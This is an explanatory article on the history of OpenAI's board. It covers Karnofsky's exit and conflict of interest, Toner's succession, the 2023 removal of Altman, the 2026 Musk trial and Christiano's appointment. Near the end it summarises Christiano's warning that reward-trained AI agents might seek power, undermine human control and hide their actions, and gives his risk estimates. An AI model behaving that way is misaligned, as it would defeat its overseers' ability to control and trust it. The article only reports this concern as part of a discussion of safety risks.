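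Given the vote, Karnofsky may have had more than one reason to leave. But he stayed for more than two years after it, and at least four months after the Amodeis had gone. That delay and the lack of any public protest count against the idea that he left in protest against Altman. In the months between the Amodeis' departure and his own, he may have recused himself from sensitive business while the board looked for a new director, or the directors may have seen no urgency in resolving his conflict of interest until Anthropic was a public competitor. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which explanation is right.

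### Later disclosures and the job at Anthropic

Karnofsky was more open about the conflict of interest after he left. In early 2023, as he prepared to work on safety standards for AI companies, he wrote on an effective altruism forum that his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her equity in Anthropic. She had made no such pledge about her equity in OpenAI. When he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, his profile there disclosed his "financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse".

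The OpenAI holding matters because directors with a stake in OpenAI LP could not vote on some board decisions. Daniela Amodei most likely received her equity as an employee, in which case Karnofsky had an indirect interest in the company while he was on its board. He has not said how much either holding is worth, or whether he told the board about her OpenAI equity.

Critics on the forum asked how Karnofsky would manage the conflict of interest. One pointed out that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing disclosures of staff relationships in 2017, when he was running it. In response to such concerns, Karnofsky said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He later added that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, and that almost everything he argued for would, if anything, make his family's shares less valuable. He accepted that this would not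 reassure everyone.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company made no announcement, and Mathews and Goldman reported the hire a month later, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He became a member of technical staff under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. In the introduction to an October 2025 interview with him, Robert Wiblin wrote that Karnofsky made the decision partly because of the number of useful safety projects now within reach. Wiblin added that Karnofsky's financial stake made it impossible for people to see him as independent.

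Karnofsky's later job at Anthropic doesn't show that he left OpenAI's board in 2021 to help Anthropic. His marriage would have forced him off the board whether or not he planned to work there one day. He took the job more than three years after leaving the board, and spent most of that time at Open Philanthropy and then at Carnegie. As late as 2023, he wrote that he might have to give up working on AI safety standards altogether because of the conflict of interest.

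## The board after Karnofsky, 2021 to 2026

### How Toner got the seat

Helen Toner, Karnofsky's successor, had a similar background. She had worked on AI policy at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, where she recommended grants on the subject in 2017. In January 2019 she became director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Georgetown University set up with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

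The Australian Financial Review reported in November 2023 that Karnofsky had invited Toner to replace him. Loeber had inferred much the same a few days earlier from Karnofsky and Toner's shared employer and his own belief that the seat was permanent. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, Toner said she thought OpenAI had wanted her because she had worked on AI policy when few people did, knew about China and national security, and had taken the idea of human-level AI seriously for years. She did not say in that answer who had invited her. Both accounts could be true, since Karnofsky may have proposed her and the other directors may have accepted her on her merits.

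Either way, Karnofsky could recommend a successor but had no known right to appoint one. The directors elected new members, so Toner would have needed five of the nine votes, assuming a simple majority. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had only "vague knowledge" of her link to Open Philanthropy. He would probably have remembered if the board had thought Open Philanthropy was entitled to fill the seat, though he was answering four years later.

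### From nine directors to six

Throughout 2022 the board had nine members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Reid Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd and Toner. Hoffman left in January 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments. Zilis resigned in March without a public explanation. Hurd left in July to run for president. His departure was almost unavoidable because US law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns.

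Musk, Karnofsky and Hoffman all left with a conflict of interest as the stated reason, but their conflicts differed. Musk ran companies that competed with OpenAI for researchers. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer pointed out that he had helped recruit the scientist Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to Tesla. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, the jury also saw an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with approaches to OpenAI's staff. Karnofsky's conflict came through his wife, and nobody has accused him of anything similar. Hoffman's came from his investments and was the least direct of the three.

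The official explanation is also more doubtful for Musk and Hoffman. Musk had lost a struggle for control. A reader of Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out.

The board did not treat every conflict of interest as a reason for a director to leave. Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, while she was a director. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it, and the board decided she could stay. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report on her testimony, she had asked Musk before joining the board whether she should stay close to OpenAI's founders to "keep information flowing", and he said yes. She testified that as a director she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him.

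Like Karnofsky, she had a family tie to someone with a stake in another AI company. The main difference is that Anthropic was already a direct competitor when Karnofsky left, whereas Musk did not found his AI laboratory, xAI, until 2023. D'Angelo also stayed, although his company had launched Poe, a chatbot platform that partly competed with OpenAI. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned.

The board used recusal for narrower conflicts. Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion, a fusion company from which OpenAI was considering buying energy. They disclosed the interest and did not vote on the deal.

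After Musk left the board in 2018, D'Angelo joined within about two months. The board replaced Karnofsky just as quickly, and his replacement may have joined before he left. But by November 2023, the board had not replaced any of the three directors who left that year. Newspapers reported a stalemate over whom to appoint.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom Willison (2023) quoted, explained the stalemate as a contest for control. The six remaining directors were three OpenAI executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). If the executives voted together, neither group could outvote the other. Without Toner, the executives would have outnumbered the outsiders three to two. They could then have appointed new directors until Altman had a lasting majority on the board meant to supervise him.

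This theory would explain a dispute in October 2023. Toner had co-written a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safety record and compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman complained to her about it. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and that at one point he supported the idea. But Altman could not rely on Sutskever's vote. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year.

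### The vote to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They then removed Brockman from the board. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them.

Four votes were a majority on the six-member board, but a nine-member board would have required five. The table shows how the result might have changed with a different board, assuming that dismissal needed a majority of all the directors in office and that everyone else voted as they did.

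| Board in November 2023 | Directors | Majority | Votes to remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual board | 6 | 4 | 4 | Altman removed |
| Karnofsky in Toner's place, voting to remove | 6 | 4 | 4 | Altman removed |
| Karnofsky in Toner's place, recused | 6 | 4 | 3 | Altman stays |
| An Altman supporter in Toner's place | 6 | 4 | 3 | Altman stays |
| Nobody in Toner's place | 5 | 3 | 3 | Altman removed |
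| One extra Altman supporter | 7 | 4 | 4 | Altman removed |
| Two extra Altman supporters | 8 | 5 | 4 | Altman stays |
| Three extra Altman supporters | 9 | 5 | 4 | Altman stays |

Toner joined the board because Karnofsky left, and the motion to remove Altman needed her vote. But Karnofsky might also have voted to remove him. He had declined to support Altman's plan for the for-profit arm in 2019, and his wife and brother-in-law had left OpenAI after falling out with Altman.

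However, his tie to Anthropic would have made it very hard for him to vote at all. If he had recused himself, the other three votes would have been one short, unless the rule counted only votes cast. His departure may therefore have mattered because a director who was free to vote took the place of one who would probably have had to recuse himself.

Toner also influenced events before the vote. Sutskever said in his deposition that he and Toner had discussed Altman's management. At the request of one or more of the three outside directors, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those three because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever might have been slower to confide in Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president.

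Loeber put more weight on the three vacancies. He thought the dismissal would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. A seventh director might have talked the others out of the dismissal or warned Altman. One extra vote would not have saved him, though, because four is also a majority of seven.

Two more Altman supporters on the board would have blocked the dismissal, even if Karnofsky had still been a director and voted for it. The vacancies therefore probably mattered more than Karnofsky's departure, if at least two of the missing directors would have backed Altman. Zilis might not have. She considered Altman a friend, but she testified that several incidents had made her worry about his candour. The proposed Helion deal, which she thought was a major bet on an unproven technology, had given her a bad feeling in the pit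 of her stomach. If she had voted to remove him, the motion would have passed with five votes out of nine.

### Toner, McCauley and Anthropic

The day after the vote, Loeber argued that Toner and McCauley were too closely connected to be independent of each other. Both sat on the six-member advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Another adviser worked at Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of the group's funding. Loeber thought two directors with such similar commitments would predictably vote together. He also saw "a hint of corporate conflict" because of Open Philanthropy's link to Anthropic. He stressed that he was not accusing anyone of acting on a conflict.

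He would have asked McCauley to give up her seat to someone more independent. Ideally he would have asked Toner to do the same, but he believed that Open Philanthropy had paid for her seat, which overstates the 2017 deal. He did not mention that Toner's employer also owed its existence to Open Philanthropy's money.

One of OpenAI's lawyers later raised the same connection at Sutskever's deposition. The lawyer asked about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, then about Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and the Amodeis' positions at Anthropic.

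After the dismissal, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of both, which made the connection look worse. Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", as Drew reported for The Information. He said that Toner had suggested the idea and that the other directors were much keener on it than he was. Toner publicly disputed his account, the Marketing AI Institute reported. The talks soon collapsed over practical obstacles. If Karnofsky had still been a director, he would have had to decide whether to put his brother-in-law in charge of OpenAI.

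Loeber had a reasonable point about appearances, but the ties don't explain the dismissal well. Toner had moved to Georgetown about two years before the Amodeis founded Anthropic, and sharing its founders' view of AI risk did not give her a stake in the company. The ties also can't account for all four votes. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate", yet he still concluded that the board should dismiss Altman. D'Angelo also voted for the dismissal, and Loeber's complaint about him concerned D'Angelo's own chatbot business.

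Toner has said that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. In a May 2024 interview, which Hetzner (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the subject, she said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

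### Whether safety advocates gave up the seat too easily

Altman returned as chief executive within five days, after most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined.

In a later online discussion of the 2017 grant, one commenter argued that the grant was defensible and that the real mistake was losing the board seat. The commenter called the seat probably one of the most important assets held by people worried about AI risk. At the start of 2023, roughly half the board seemed to take those worries seriously, and a year later none of its members did. The commenter saw little sign that anyone had fought to keep the seat.

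The main reply is that Karnofsky could nominate Toner but could not force the board to accept her, and that Toner could not pass the seat on. The reader of Loeber's timeline who wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out had already made this argument. The reader based it on a supposed three-year limit to the deal, but OpenAI's bylaws lead to the same conclusion.

The complaint also dates the loss of the seat too early. In 2021 the seat passed to Toner, who shared Karnofsky's concerns, and this was about the best result his supporters could have hoped for. They lost it in November 2023, when Toner used it against Altman and failed. She could have kept a low profile to protect her place, but she could not have done much to supervise the chief executive without ever challenging him.

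Forum readers disagreed about the grant while its outcome was still uncertain. On 18 November 2023, one thought it still looked like a good bet but worried that Altman might return and remove the safety-minded directors. Another later pointed out that betting markets had shown a good chance of Altman staying out, and that critics would have judged the grant's influence very differently if he had. That is a fair point about the decision to make the grant, but Open Philanthropy's former circle still ended up with no one on the board.

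### The 2026 trial

Toner and McCauley gave further evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Musk's lawyers played recordings of both women's depositions to a jury in Oakland in May 2026.

Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Part of her evidence was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. GPT-4 Turbo also came out without a review in November 2023, after Altman told the board that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo had relied on second-hand information about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed.

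McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lying and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. She also said she joined the board in November 2018, a date that was unclear from OpenAI's tax returns.

Their testimony supports Toner's explanation of the vote, though both women were defending their own decision and Musk's side chose which excerpts to play. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, said a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. News reports of the two depositions do not mention Karnofsky, so they do not help explain how Toner came to succeed him.

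The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours of deliberation. According to Fortune (2026), it found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

### Christiano and the present board

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, told the same jury that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI partly addressed that concern in August 2024, when it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, to the board. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee and now chairs it.

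In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The company and the Foundation each have a board, and their newer members include David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI was then considering selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027.

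On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of Karnofsky's housemates at the time of the 2017 grant, to its board. Since leaving OpenAI, Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation specified that he is a full member of its board and of the Safety and Security Committee, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including the company. OpenAI appears to have announced no further change to either board by early December 2026.

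Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explained that he thought people could lose control of AI very soon. He gave two main reasons:

- AI systems may soon be able to do all of AI research themselves. He thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade.
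- Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. This could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing, and he thought recent incidents had shown that the danger was real.

He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it "rises to the occasion", and he did not want people to read his appointment as an endorsement of its safety practices. He asked them to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

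Karnofsky and Christiano both hoped to make OpenAI safer from the inside. Karnofsky joined the board as part of a funding deal, when OpenAI was short of cash and his employer's money mattered, whereas Christiano's seat did not depend on a grant. The 2017 arrangement would be hard to repeat now. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in May that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, so another $30 million would make little difference to it.

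Christiano is also an alignment specialist who had worked at OpenAI, whereas Karnofsky was a grantmaker who relied on technical advisers, including Christiano. But Karnofsky had a vote on the single board that controlled all of OpenAI, while Christiano votes only at the Foundation and not on the board of the company that builds the models.
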